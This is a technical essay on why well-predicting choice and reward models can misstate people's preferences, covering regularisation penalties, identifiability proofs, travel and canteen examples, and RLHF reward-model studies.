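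To predict how someone would respond to a higher price, the analyst changes x_k but keeps q at its original value. The correction then doesn't affect the slopes, so the value of time is still w_time/w_cost, as in the logit. When predicting the choices of new people, this model's accuracy was 5.7 to 6.8 percentage points higher than the logit's on the Swiss data, 1.5 points higher on the London data, and 3.3 to 3.6 points higher on the wearables data.

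The guarantee depends on keeping q fixed. When the team let the foundation model react to the new price, the median value of time differed from the logit's by 10% to 38%, depending on the travel mode and model. With q fixed, the correction greatly improves prediction but leaves the Swiss estimate at 91.6 francs an hour, so the combined model keeps any error in the logit's value of time. The accuracy gain is therefore not evidence that the logit's value of time is right.

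The team also tried estimating everything at once, by adding α·log q_k to each option's utility and fitting α together with the weights. This predicted slightly better than the two-stage model, but the cost weight shrank to between 0% and 17% of its value in the plain logit. In 16 of the 50 refits (ten resamples for each of five combinations of data and foundation model), the cost weight hit its limit of zero, which makes the trade-off ratio undefined. This happened in nine of the ten refits for TabPFN on the Swiss data, and the remaining refit gave a value of 1.2 francs for an hour of travel. For TabPFN on the wearables data, the median willingness to pay for a security label was $411.

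### A line of equally good fits

Wang and colleagues prove that joint fitting can leave the cost weight undetermined, however much data there is. Suppose an option's cost can be worked out exactly from the foundation model's probabilities, so that cost_k = κ_k(q) for some function κ_k. Take the best-fitting weights and correction. Now add any number c to the cost weight, and subtract c·κ_k(q) from the correction. The utility of option k changes by

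c·cost_k − c·κ_k(q) = 0

The utilities, probabilities and log-likelihood are all the same as before. Each value of c that leaves the cost weight negative gives an equally good fit, and these fits form a line. The proof assumes that the correction is flexible enough to include the extra term. If it can only approximate that term, the fits along the line are almost equally good.

For example, suppose the weights are −2 for an hour of travel and −0.1 for a franc of cost, so an hour is worth 20 francs. If we change the cost weight to −0.01 and the correction subtracts another 0.09 per franc, the predictions stay the same, but by the ratio of the two weights an hour is now worth 200 francs. A cost weight of −0.2 with a correction that adds 0.1 per franc also gives the same predictions, but makes an hour worth 10 francs.

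Held-out choices can't distinguish between these fits as long as cost and q have the same relation in the held-out data. The same cancellation then occurs, so every point on the line gives each held-out choice the same probability. Cross-validation therefore gives all these fits the same score, including those whose values of time differ by a factor of twenty.

A small L2 penalty does lead to one answer, but the answer comes from the penalty. Suppose the correction is b times the cost. The data then determine only the sum w + b, which is −0.1. If the penalty weights w and b equally, it is smallest when both are −0.05, so the value of an hour doubles from 20 francs to 40. This happens however small λ is, because the data fit every pair with that sum equally well. If the penalty on b is only a ninth as strong as the penalty on w, the cost weight becomes −0.01 and an hour is worth 200 francs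 again. In a real neural network, the result also depends on how the network represents the correction and on its random starting values.

A large penalty doesn't recover the original weight either. In the example, it still splits the weight equally between w and b, but shrinks both halves and the weight on time. It also makes the predictions worse, as λ = 10 did for the price choices in the price-and-safety data.

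Real data only approximate the theorem's assumption. In the two travel data sets, q explained 27% to 54% of the variation in cost, and for wearables it explained 77% to 96%. Even so, when the team trained the weights and the neural correction together, the cost weight shrank by a factor of 2.8 to 4.3 in the travel data and roughly doubled for wearables. The theorem shows that the weight can end up almost anywhere but, as the team acknowledge, it doesn't predict where.

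On the Swiss data, this joint training also lowered the value of time from 91.6 francs to between 66 and 74, so the time weight must have shrunk proportionally more than the cost weight. The ratio would still pass a check against the published range of 50 to 100 francs, even though both weights had collapsed.

Fitting in two stages avoids the problem because it fits the ordinary weights to the choices first. This convention is reasonable, but it is the analyst's decision, since every point on the line fits the data equally well. *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* (2026) describes another approach, which gives the neural network only the variables that the ordinary part of the utility leaves out. This works if those variables don't predict cost, but if they include trip length, the network can reconstruct much of the fare.

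### Penalising the wrong direction instead of the size

Feng and colleagues had already shown that what a penalty acts on can matter more than its strength. They fitted neural networks to travel surveys from Chicago and London by minimising the prediction loss plus λ times a penalty on the slopes of demand. Their direction penalty sums only the slopes with the wrong sign, as when the probability of driving rises with its cost. Their size penalty sums the squares of all the slopes.

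When the size penalty acts on the slopes of utility, it is closely related to the ordinary L2 penalty. In a linear model, the slope of utility with respect to an attribute is that attribute's weight, so the penalty reduces to the sum of squared weights. The table gives averages over ten training runs on the Chicago data, tested on 2,000 trips.

| Model | Held-out log-likelihood | Strong regularity |
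|---|---|---|
| Logit | −1426.3 | 0.998 |
| Network, no penalty | −1351.9 | 0.888 |
| Network, direction penalty on probabilities | −1344.3 | 0.990 |
| Network, size penalty on utilities | −1362.0 | 0.706 |

The direction penalty removed nearly all the perverse responses and slightly improved the predictions, though by not much more than the variation between training runs. The size penalty made both worse. Weak regularity fell from 0.922 to 0.756 under the size penalty, so predicted demand rose with cost in about a quarter of cases. The ranking was the same when the two penalties were compared on the same quantity. When each was applied to probabilities, strong regularity was 0.990 with the direction penalty and 0.857 with the size penalty.

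A squared penalty treats a slope of +0.1 the same as a slope of −0.1, so it shrinks sensible responses as readily as absurd ones. Smaller weights are therefore not necessarily more plausible. As λ became very large, the demand curves went flat and strong regularity approached zero, because the model had again shrunk toward indifference and described travellers who ignored the cost of travel.

### How λ trades fit for regularity

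With 10,000 trips, a stronger direction penalty generally raised regularity but worsened the fit. The fit barely worsened up to about λ = 0.1, but the log-likelihood dropped noticeably beyond λ = 10. Feng and colleagues chose λ by considering both prediction and regularity on a validation set. This is a sensible compromise, but it requires judging how much of one to give up for the other.

The conflict was weaker in small samples. With only 1,000 Chicago trips for training and validation, the direction penalty raised the network's strong regularity from 0.664 to 0.985 and improved the log-likelihood on 500 test trips from −375.1 to −367.9. Knowing which way people respond to cost is more useful when there are fewer choices to learn it from. In the small London sample, however, the same penalty raised regularity from 0.904 to 0.999 but worsened the log-likelihood from −322.6 to −328.8.

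The most revealing test used trips more expensive than those in the training data. Feng and colleagues sorted 10,000 trips by driving cost, fitted and tuned the models on the cheaper 80%, and tested them on the rest. For public transport costs in London, the unpenalised network had a strong regularity of only 0.185 on the expensive trips. A direction penalty on utilities raised it to 0.979.

| London networks | Log-likelihood, cheaper validation trips | Log-likelihood, expensive test trips |
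|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −698.5 | −1137.9 |
| Direction penalty on utilities | −713.6 | −1108.4 |

The unpenalised network scored better than the penalised one on ordinary held-out data, but predicted worse once costs moved outside the range seen in training. An analyst choosing between them by validation likelihood would have picked the wrong one for forecasting the effect of a fare increase.

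Plausible responses didn't guarantee good predictions, though. On the expensive Chicago trips, the logit had a strong regularity of 0.984 and a log-likelihood of −2025.7. The unpenalised network had a strong regularity of only 0.317 but predicted better, with a log-likelihood of −1356.1. The logit got the direction of people's responses right but was far too rigid to predict their choices at those costs.

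### Whose expectations?

All these checks depend on what an analyst expects people to want. An analyst who keeps only the fits that match those expectations may learn nothing new. This is a serious objection, and the published ranges don't fully answer it. According to Feng and colleagues, choice modellers who get a positive cost weight usually revise the model or the data until the weight is negative. If earlier studies filtered their results in this way, agreement with them is weaker evidence than it appears.

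Some expectations have better support than others. Most people would rather pay less for the same thing, and an analyst can defend that assumption without citing earlier estimates. A claim that an hour of travel must be worth between £5 and £20 depends on wages, the purpose of the trip, and how earlier researchers built their models. It therefore makes sense to test the direction of a response to cost more strictly than its size.

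A fitted weight with an unexpected sign can still reflect a real preference. Someone may choose a more expensive smartwatch because they take the price as evidence of quality, and a commuter may prefer a slower train because they can work on it. Hess, Bierlaire and Polak (2005), in *Estimation of value of travel-time savings using Mixed Logit models*, discuss models that let the time weight vary between people, which can imply that some travellers like longer journeys. They warn that such a weight may reflect comfort or activities during the journey that the model leaves out. The commuter's real preference for being able to work could then appear as a liking for longer travel time.

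Asking people to explain their choices can help test whether fitted utilities are plausible. Ryan, Watson and Entwistle, in *Rationalising the 'irrational'*, had people think aloud as they answered a choice survey. Some people who failed the standard tests of rationality gave reasons that made sense. Often they had inferred something about an option that the survey didn't mention. Lancsar and Louviere, in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, argue against deleting such answers, because this can remove valid preferences and bias the sample.

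An odd preference that is real, rather than a fault in the model, should also reappear when the analyst refits the model or collects more choices from the same person. It should weaken when the analyst adds the missing information to the survey, for example that two watches are of equal quality. The network that predicted more driving above $25 fails the first test, because other runs on the same data didn't show the same pattern. The pattern also appeared where observations were scarce.

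Forcing a weight to have the expected sign removes this evidence. Feng and colleagues tested such a constraint on TasteNet, a network that turns a person's characteristics into utility weights. *A Neural-embedded Choice Model* (2020) introduced the constraint because many networks can fit the same choices equally well, but not all of them imply reasonable behaviour. One version replaces any positive cost weight with zero. On the Chicago data, its weak regularity was 1.000, meaning the cost weight never had the wrong sign. But its strong regularity averaged only 0.426, meaning that in more than half the cases the fitted travellers hardly responded to cost. This made the model useless for predicting the effect of a toll.

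The jointly fitted logits of Wang and colleagues also passed trivially. They scored 100% for demand that falls with cost, even though the cost weight had hit zero in 16 of the 50 refits. It is safer to fit the model without the constraint first and check the sign of the cost weight. If the analyst then imposes the constraint, they should report how often it forces a weight to zero, and require the response to cost to exceed a minimum size as well as have the right direction. A direction penalty is easier to question than a fixed constraint, because the analyst can vary λ and see how much the expectation reduces predictive fit.

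## Why accurate prediction does not show what a person values

A fitted utility can have the expected sign, a credible size and an excellent held-out score, and still misrepresent what the person values. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Analysts want a person's utilities mainly to judge options unlike those the person has already chosen between.
2. A good held-out score shows only that the fitted choice probabilities are about right for choices like those in the data.
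3. Many different utilities produce the same choice probabilities, if each comes with a suitable choice model (the assumed rule, noise and errors included, by which utilities produce choices).
4. The score therefore can't settle which utility is right, and the one the analyst ends up with depends on the choice model and the penalty.

The equally good fits to the travel data gave values of an hour that differed by a factor of twenty, but this is a mild case because they all implied that people dislike paying. Without an assumed choice model, choices do not even determine whether a person likes or dislikes something.

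### Three explanations of the same behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives the value of each action in each situation. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes, so it plays the role of the choice model. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) = π, where π is the person's policy, the full list of what they do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows π, so the observer's predictions are perfect and more observations would add nothing.

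Even then, every reward function fits. For any R, there is a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. Armstrong and Mindermann single out three pairs:

- **Fully rational:** the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward.
- **Anti-rational:** the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward.
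- **No preferences:** the reward is zero everywhere, and the planner produces π regardless.

A person who goes to the same café every day may love it, may hate it and always do what they hate most, or may not care and go out of habit. All three explanations predict a visit tomorrow with certainty, but a friend who wanted to help would act differently on each.

The logit model excludes the anti-rational explanation by assumption, because its formula makes an option more likely as its utility rises. A formula that made an option less likely as its utility rose would give the same probabilities if the sign of every utility were also reversed.

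More data can't show which of the three pairs is right, because each already predicts what the person does in every situation. Some other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning do disappear with more data. For example, an observer who watches a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments can work out its reward function, apart from its zero point and unit. A helper that doesn't know the reward function can also do badly. Whatever policy it follows, there is some reward function for which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

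### Why the simplest explanation is no better

Statisticians usually deal with results like this by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward function. Running p on R produces π, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than π. The three pairs above are π plus a few short instructions, so they are among the simplest pairs that fit. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes only a short instruction, so a sensible explanation and its opposite are about equally simple.

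These results assume a programming language in which such instructions are short. Someone could invent a language that makes the correct explanation the shortest program, but they would need to know the correct explanation first.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that any explanation people would accept as reasonable is far from the simplest, because it would have to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The result about opposite rewards doesn't depend on this argument.

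L1 and L2 penalties have the same weakness as measures of simplicity. The sums Σ|wₖ| and Σwₖ² don't change when every weight changes sign, and the all-zero reward has the smallest penalty.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the paper, restates the problem in Bayesian terms. Evidence changes the odds between two explanations only if they give it different probabilities, so it never changes the odds between two sets of preferences that predict the same behaviour. This would be harmless in physics, where anyone could use either theory, but it matters for preferences as soon as someone acts on the inferred preferences.

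In an example from the comments below the post, someone who drinks coffee every morning may want it, or may wish to drink less but be unable to wake up without it. An AI system that tried to help would serve coffee in the first case and help the person cut down in the second. The system could also treat a person's refusal to try heroin as a mistake, because they would behave as if they wanted it once they had tried it.

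Almost everyone would reasonably reject the heroin inference and the claim that the café visitor hates cafés, but they would be relying on what they already know about people rather than on the recorded choices. Armstrong and Mindermann call such knowledge normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, will make it possible to infer the rest.

### A temptation read as a preference

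Analysts rarely consider anti-rational people. The more common danger is misspecification, in which the choice model leaves out something that affects the person's choices.

Suppose an office worker buys either fruit or crisps every day, at the same price. She values fruit more, with a utility gap of 1.10, which alone would lead her to choose fruit 75% of the time. But the canteen displays the crisps beside the till, and seeing them while she queues raises their weight in her choice by 2.20. The net gap is 1.10 in favour of crisps, so she buys crisps 75% of the time.

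An analyst who doesn't know about the temptation fits a plain logit model with one weight, the utility of crisps minus the utility of fruit. The table compares four descriptions of the shopper by their expected loss on 100 new choices at the same till.

| Description | Utility of crisps minus fruit | Predicted chance of crisps | Loss on 100 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 0 | 50% | 69 |
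| True preference, no temptation | −1.10 | 25% | 111 |
| Temptation read as preference | 1.10 | 75% | 56 |
| True preference plus temptation | −1.10 | 75% | 56 |

Treating the temptation as a preference improves the predictions. The plain logit model predicts much worse than a coin flip when it uses her true preference.

The last two descriptions make the same predictions until her circumstances change. If the canteen moves the crisps out of sight and the temptation disappears, one predicts that she will still buy crisps 75% of the time, and the other predicts 25%. If her employer wants to give her a free snack that she will be glad to have had, the description that predicts 75% implies choosing crisps, and the other implies choosing something else.

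In a 2017 essay on inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans give further examples of misspecification. In one, someone walks to a café that has already closed. A model that assumes the person knew the opening hours infers that they wanted a walk.

In a simulation, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last. One model assumes that she is rational apart from random noise. After she has waited six days, it gives a high probability that finishing matters less to her than avoiding the work. When she finishes, the model can explain the whole record only as noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns to about where it started. A second model, which allows for hyperbolic discounting (a tendency to give immediate costs and benefits extra weight), never gives a high probability that she doesn't care.

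Steinhardt and Evans also describe someone who does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. The theory that this person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. The true theory could predict all of them, but only if the analyst understands the goal and the plan almost perfectly. A few mistakes would put its score below 99%.

A theory closer to the real mechanism doesn't always predict better. Steinhardt and Evans accept that it is reasonable to expect the true theory to predict best with richer data, since the details of how someone works would reveal the goal. But they point to language modelling, where simple models of word sequences predicted text better than models built on the grammatical structure of sentences.

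### Why λ cannot repair the error

The canteen's records can show what a penalty does to a misspecified fit. With an L2 penalty of λ = 10, and crisps making up 75% of purchases throughout, the fitted weight on crisps is:

| Choices observed | Fitted weight | Distance from the true −1.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 1.84 |
| 1,000 | 1.04 | 2.14 |
| 10,000 | 1.09 | 2.19 |

The estimate gets worse as the data grow because the penalty per choice, λ/n, falls toward zero. The fitted weight therefore approaches 1.10, the value that predicts best under the wrong choice model.

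The analyst could raise λ in proportion to the number of choices, which would keep the weight at 0.74. An infinite λ would bring it to zero, but no penalty centred on zero can make this weight negative. Cross-validation wouldn't select a strong penalty, because weights near 1.10 predict best when there is plenty of data.

Adding a second parameter for temptation doesn't solve the problem if every choice takes place beside the till. The data then determine only the sum of the two parameters, here 1.10, as with the cost weight and its correction in the travel example. An L2 penalty that treats both parameters alike splits this sum equally. The true values, −1.10 and 2.20, fit the data just as well but have a larger penalty under either L1 or L2.

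### When a forecast is enough

The argument doesn't apply to uses of a choice model that don't require knowing what people value. If the canteen wants to order next month's crisps and the display won't change, the weight of 1.10 is the one it needs. Imitation learning, which trains a system to copy human behaviour, also doesn't require the true preferences.

People often want a utility because copying human choices isn't enough. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that must outperform humans, work in new environments or be interpretable. A planner who uses a value of time to justify a road is making a claim about benefits as well as a forecast of traffic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this distinction for rewards learned from people's comparisons. Optimising such a reward can produce useful behaviour, but it counts as welfare analysis only if the reward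 has a structural interpretation, meaning a defensible account of how preferences produced the comparisons.

### What choice probabilities contain

A more ambitious reply is that accurate choice probabilities already contain what an analyst needs to know. Wang and colleagues at MIT (Shenhao Wang, Qingyi Wang, Nate Bailey and Jinhua Zhao) made this case in 2019. Let s*(x) be the true probability that someone chooses an option when the attributes are x, and s(x) the fitted probability. Their "interpretation loss" is the average squared difference between the two:

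L = ∫ (s*(x) − s(x))² dP(x)

Here P is the distribution of the attributes. An analyst can use s to calculate market shares, the response to a price change, and the value of time as a ratio of two slopes. Inverting the logit formula gives the utility difference, log(s/(1 − s)).

Good prediction does keep the interpretation loss small. When the true probability is p and the model predicts q, Pinsker's inequality implies that the model's expected log-likelihood per choice is at least 2(p − q)² below the best possible. So if the shortfall is at most 0.01 per choice, the interpretation loss is at most 0.005. The MIT team also prove an upper limit on the part of the interpretation loss caused by limited data. This limit depends on the size of a neural network's weights, which L1 and L2 penalties can control, so here a penalty helps interpretation as well as prediction.

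One simulation study compared a linear logit model with a five-layer network on data sets of 100 to a million choices, with 20 or 50 attributes. When the true utility was linear, the logit did slightly better, and both models needed about 10,000 choices to get close to the lowest possible loss. When the true utility included squared terms, the logit stopped improving after about 1,000 choices, with its loss still well above the minimum, while the network reached the minimum at 100,000 to a million choices. In the hardest test, the true utility also included products of attributes, and the data given to the models left out 5 of the 20 attributes or 20 of the 50. Neither model could then reach the minimum, but the network still had the lower prediction and interpretation losses.

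This is good evidence that flexible models can estimate choice probabilities well, but weaker evidence that they can estimate slopes well. Suppose the true probability of driving falls by 5 percentage points per dollar, and the fitted curve adds a ripple of 1 point up and down that repeats every 63 cents. The interpretation loss is only 0.00005, but at some prices the fitted probability rises by 5 points per dollar, which would give the value of time the wrong sign. The average over P also gives little weight to rare choices and none to choices outside the data.

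The larger problem is treating log(s/(1 − s)) as a measure of what the person values. The analyst's fitted probability of 75% is exactly right for the office worker at the till, so the interpretation loss is zero, but the formula still gives a preference for crisps. The simulations couldn't reveal this error because every simulated person chose according to their true utility plus logit noise. If that assumption holds, the MIT team are right that accurate probabilities give an analyst most of what they need.

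### More varied choices

Economists often reply that a wider range of choices can identify a utility, meaning single it out from its rivals. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains when this works for people who plan ahead. The logit formula turns choice probabilities into differences in Q, the value of an action including everything expected to follow from it:

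log(π(a|s) / π(b|s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s. Many combinations of rewards, beliefs and patience give the same differences in Q, so the analyst needs further assumptions. If the analyst knows the rewards, as with a tennis player who serves to win the game, the choices can help reveal the player's beliefs. To learn rewards instead, analysts often make the strong assumption that people's beliefs about the future are accurate.

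Observing the office worker in more varied settings would help too. Suppose she also orders snacks a day ahead on 100 occasions, with no crisps in sight, and chooses fruit 75 times. The plain logit model with a single weight can't fit both sets of choices, because it predicts the same choices in both settings. A model with a preference of 1.10 for fruit and a temptation of 2.20 at the till matches the observed rates in both.

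But so does a model in which she prefers crisps by 1.10 and feels guilt when ordering ahead that adds 2.20 in favour of fruit. To choose between the models, the analyst must decide which setting better reveals what she values. Steinhardt and Evans mention the widespread idea that people's choices are closer to their values when they have had time to reflect, which would favour the orders made a day ahead. That assumption is sensible, but the 200 choices don't establish it.

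The example of Bob, a long-term smoker, is harder. Bob would continue to smoke even if a universally effective treatment were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that he values smoking therefore predicts his behaviour across a wide range of situations, including many hypothetical ones. People who doubt the theory do so because of what they know about addiction.

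Experiments can rule out some explanations that passive observation can't. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) considers users with confirmation bias, who learn more from feedback that agrees with them. An observer can't distinguish such a user from an unbiased user whose rewards have a different scale, so the paper turns to active intervention. An experimenter who sets the rewards knows their scale and can rule out a difference in scale as the explanation.

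### Richer models of human error

Another reply is to describe people's mistakes more accurately. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies this to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons of an AI system's outputs, then train the system to score well on it. The standard choice model multiplies every utility gap by a fixed number β, and a lower β makes the modelled choices noisier. The paper instead lowers β in contexts where cognitive biases are likely to distort people's judgement.

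When the analyst fits the office worker's 200 choices with β set to ½ at the till and 1 for orders made a day ahead, the utility gap is 0.40 in favour of fruit. Swapping the two values of β gives a gap of 0.40 in favour of crisps. Both fits have exactly the same log-likelihood, so which snack she is inferred to prefer depends entirely on which setting the analyst considers less reliable.

The best evidence for richer models comes from De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (2024) studies context effects, in which adding an option changes how people choose among the others. Suppose a travel agent offers trips to Paris and London, both with free coffee. Adding a London trip without coffee can make the London trip with coffee more popular.

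The CRCS model follows a psychological theory in which people see each option's utility only roughly and also compare the options attribute by attribute, with occasional mistakes. A rival model, LCL, learns from the data how the utility weights shift with the average attributes of the options on offer, without a theory of why context matters. A third model, LC-CRCS, combines the two.

The team fitted the models to people's judgements of which of two voting districts was more compact. They then used the fitted utilities to rank other sets of districts, and compared these rankings with ones that small groups of participants had made separately. Kendall's τ measures the agreement, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

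| Model | Held-out loss | Agreement with separate rankings (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 3,432 | 0.162 |
| LCL | 3,305 | 0.286 |
| CRCS | 3,371 | 0.622 |
| LC-CRCS | 3,276 | 0.525 |

LCL predicted held-out choices better than CRCS, but its utilities agreed much less with the rankings. An analyst choosing between the two by predictive score would have picked LCL, the model with the less accurate utilities. LC-CRCS predicted best and also did well against the rankings, so good prediction and accurate utilities don't always conflict.

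The two columns come from different fits. For the rankings, De Peuter and colleagues refitted the models to all the choices and added a penalty on the parameters that describe human error. They call this penalty essential for agreement with the rankings. For CRCS and LC-CRCS, it was a prior based on their understanding of how those parameters work. So regularisation can improve inferred utilities when it is based on knowledge of how people choose, which is not true of a penalty that just pulls the utility weights toward zero.

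There are also only six sets of rankings, and the participants judged compactness rather than saying what they wanted. Even so, few studies check inferred utilities against anything except more choices.

### What a failed prediction rules out

A bad predictive score can prove a utility wrong only when the analyst trusts the choice model, because the score depends on both. In the plain logit model, the office worker's true preference scored 111, which is worse than the 69 for a coin flip. An analyst who rejected every utility that predicted worse than chance would have rejected the right one.

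A failed prediction is more informative when the person is unlikely to have chosen by mistake. If someone has plenty of time, understands both options and still repeatedly rejects the one with the higher fitted utility, the fitted utility is probably wrong. Failed predictions can therefore rule out candidate utilities, and they do so more reliably when the analyst designs choices in which the usual biases have little effect.

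### Watching someone who is still learning

People also make mistakes because they haven't yet found out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who is still learning, such as a viewer trying out different kinds of film. They find that what an observer can infer from this person depends on how the person learns.

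A "no-regret" learner's average shortfall from the best fixed choice shrinks to zero over time. An observer can learn what such a person likes best by guessing that it is whatever they chose last. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee recovering the rest of the reward function, however long the observer watches. For example, a viewer who likes thrillers best and chooses them from the start has no regret, but an observer can't tell from those choices whether the viewer likes comedies almost as much or can't stand them.

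A Boltzmann learner always chooses with some randomness, taking each action with probability proportional to exp(βR), where R is the learner's current estimate of the action's reward. These estimates approach the true rewards over time. Suppose β is 1 and a viewer's true rewards are 1 for thrillers, 0.9 for comedies and −1 for horror. The viewer will end up watching them about 49%, 44% and 7% of the time, and the natural log of 49/44 is about 0.1, which is the true difference in reward between thrillers and comedies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the rewards from such frequencies.

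An observer can learn more from a person who keeps making mistakes than from one who makes none, as long as the mistakes follow a known rule. For this method, the observer needs to know β and the sum of all the rewards. If the observer believed that β was 2 when it was 1, every estimated gap between rewards would be half its true size.

### Rewards that a system optimises

AI developers use learned rewards on outputs unlike the ones people compared. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that training pushes a system toward whatever outputs the reward model scores highly, and the reward model may be wrong about those outputs. Held-out accuracy measures only how well the reward model predicts the original kinds of comparison.

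Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, found such errors in three robot reward models, all trained mainly on successful behaviour. On simple tasks such as picking up an object, the models ranked pairs of attempts as human judges did 72% to 77% of the time. On tool-use tasks, agreement fell to 52% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. When a robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl it had been told to avoid, all three models still gave the robot high rewards.

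The form of the reward model also affects how accurately it scores unfamiliar outputs. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two types that can share the same data, loss function and underlying language model. An explicit reward model calculates a score from the language model's internal representation of a response, while an implicit one uses the probability that the language model assigns to the response. The implicit models were usually less accurate than the explicit ones when responses had been paraphrased or translated, but did as well or better on new subjects such as mathematics and code. They were often less accurate on familiar data too, so a held-out test could have revealed some of the weakness, but not how the ranking would change with the kind of new data.

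Developers mostly judge reward models by ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model gives the preferred output the higher reward. Like percentage correct in a choice model, this measure ignores the size of the gaps between the options' values. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that these gaps matter for training. If a reward model ranks everything correctly but gives almost equal rewards to the usual outputs of the system being trained, that system improves very slowly. A less accurate reward model with larger gaps can train it more effectively.

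Some errors in the reward speed up training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, simulated a system whose possible outputs had true rewards of 1, 0.8 or −1, and which at first produced the 0.8 output more often than the best one. When trained on the true rewards, the system moved toward the 0.8 output and stayed there for a long time. When the researchers changed the reward for that output to −1, the system went straight to the best output. The false reward led to good behaviour sooner, although it rated a good output as one of the worst. Good behaviour after training therefore does not prove that the reward describes what people value.

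Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using a separate reward model to stand in for people's true preferences. They checked whether the more accurate reward models led to larger improvements. The correlation was below 0.4 for every measure of ranking accuracy they tried, including measures that ignored errors unlikely to do harm, and in some settings it was negative.

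The log-likelihood can be just as poor a guide to the results of training. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared several methods of learning rewards from preferences. The methods' log-likelihoods differed markedly, but policies trained on the learned rewards performed about equally well on 12 simulated control tasks.

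## Other ways to set the penalty

Held-out prediction can't show what a person values, so an analyst who wants the weights themselves needs another reason to choose a particular λ. On the price-and-safety data, cross-validation chose the weakest penalty tested, which made safety 2.8 times as important as price. Other rules give safety-to-price ratios from 2.0 down to 0.07.

### A stated belief

The most direct rule is to ask someone who knows the subject a question about a single choice. Suppose a person has faced one choice in which only safety differed, and took the safer option. How likely are they to do the same next time? Call the answer q. With one choice out of one, the L2 equation for the fitted weight is 1 − σ(w) = λw. Setting σ(w) equal to q gives

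λ = (1 − q) / ln(q / (1 − q))

Glickman asks the same question about two players and a single game, and turns the answer into δ invented choices each way:

δ = (1 − q) / (2q − 1)

| Answer q | λ | Safety weight | Safety ÷ price | Invented choices each way | Safety weight with invented choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 1.55 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.61 |
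| 0.9 | 0.046 | 2.72 | 2.0 | 0.125 | 2.83 |

The two versions nearly agree. Both use a prior centred at zero and treat the fitted weight as exact. If the analyst averages over the whole posterior instead, the predicted probability of a repeat at λ = 0.23 is 71% rather than the stated 75%.

The answer doesn't depend on the 102 choices, so two lucky safety choices can't reduce λ to zero. Glickman thinks expert judgement may suit sparse or highly separated data better than cross-validation does. An analyst can also ask about each attribute separately and use a different λ for each. But few people could say whether their q is 0.6 or 0.9, and the ratio of safety to price nearly quadruples between those values.

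Using a software default is still a choice of penalty strength. *Notes on Regularization*, part of the documentation for choix, a package that fits paired comparisons, recommends starting at about 0.0001 if the fitting algorithm fails to converge. If that penalty is treated as a prior belief about an attribute weight, observing one choice makes a repeat of it more than 99.9% likely.

In 1993 David Firth proposed a penalty to reduce the bias of maximum likelihood estimates, and it has no strength to choose. In the price-and-safety model it adds half an invented choice each way to each attribute, so it gives the same weights as Glickman's method with q = 0.75. Varin and Firth tried it on 28 seasons of English Premier League football, fitting models to the early matches and predicting the rest. It predicted better than maximum likelihood in every season, though ridge regression typically did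 better still. But because the penalty is designed to reduce bias, it would match anyone's beliefs about car buyers only by coincidence.

### Empirical Bayes

Empirical Bayes estimates the prior from the data. The analyst assumes that the weights are draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/λ, then picks the λ that makes the observed choices most probable once all possible weights have been averaged over. This average is the marginal likelihood:

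L(λ) = ∫ exp(ℓ(w)) · p(w | λ) dw

With many items the integral has many dimensions, and Varin and Firth found a way round it for paired comparisons. Their method looks at pairs of comparisons that share an item, such as A against B and A against C. A pair is concordant if A won both or lost both, and discordant otherwise. If all the items are equally strong, half the pairs should be concordant. As the differences in strength grow without limit, the share rises to two-thirds. With c concordant and d discordant pairs, the estimate is

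τ = (c − d) / (c + d), λ = (1 − 2 sin(πτ/2)) / sin(πτ/2)

Suppose ten items each face five different opponents, and five of the items win four comparisons and the other five win one. Each item's five comparisons form six concordant pairs and four discordant ones, so τ is 0.2 and λ is 1.24. For sparse data, Varin and Firth add one imaginary pair of each kind per item, which raises λ here to 1.86. These values are for the normal-curve model, and the equivalent λ for a logit model is roughly a third as large.

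Using the formula avoids refitting the model and choosing folds, which is hard when the comparisons have no natural grouping. In simulations of 120 combinations of tournament size, amount of data and spread of strengths, its predictions were almost always indistinguishable by eye from those of cross-validation. They also remained good when a few items were much stronger or weaker than would be expected under a normal distribution.

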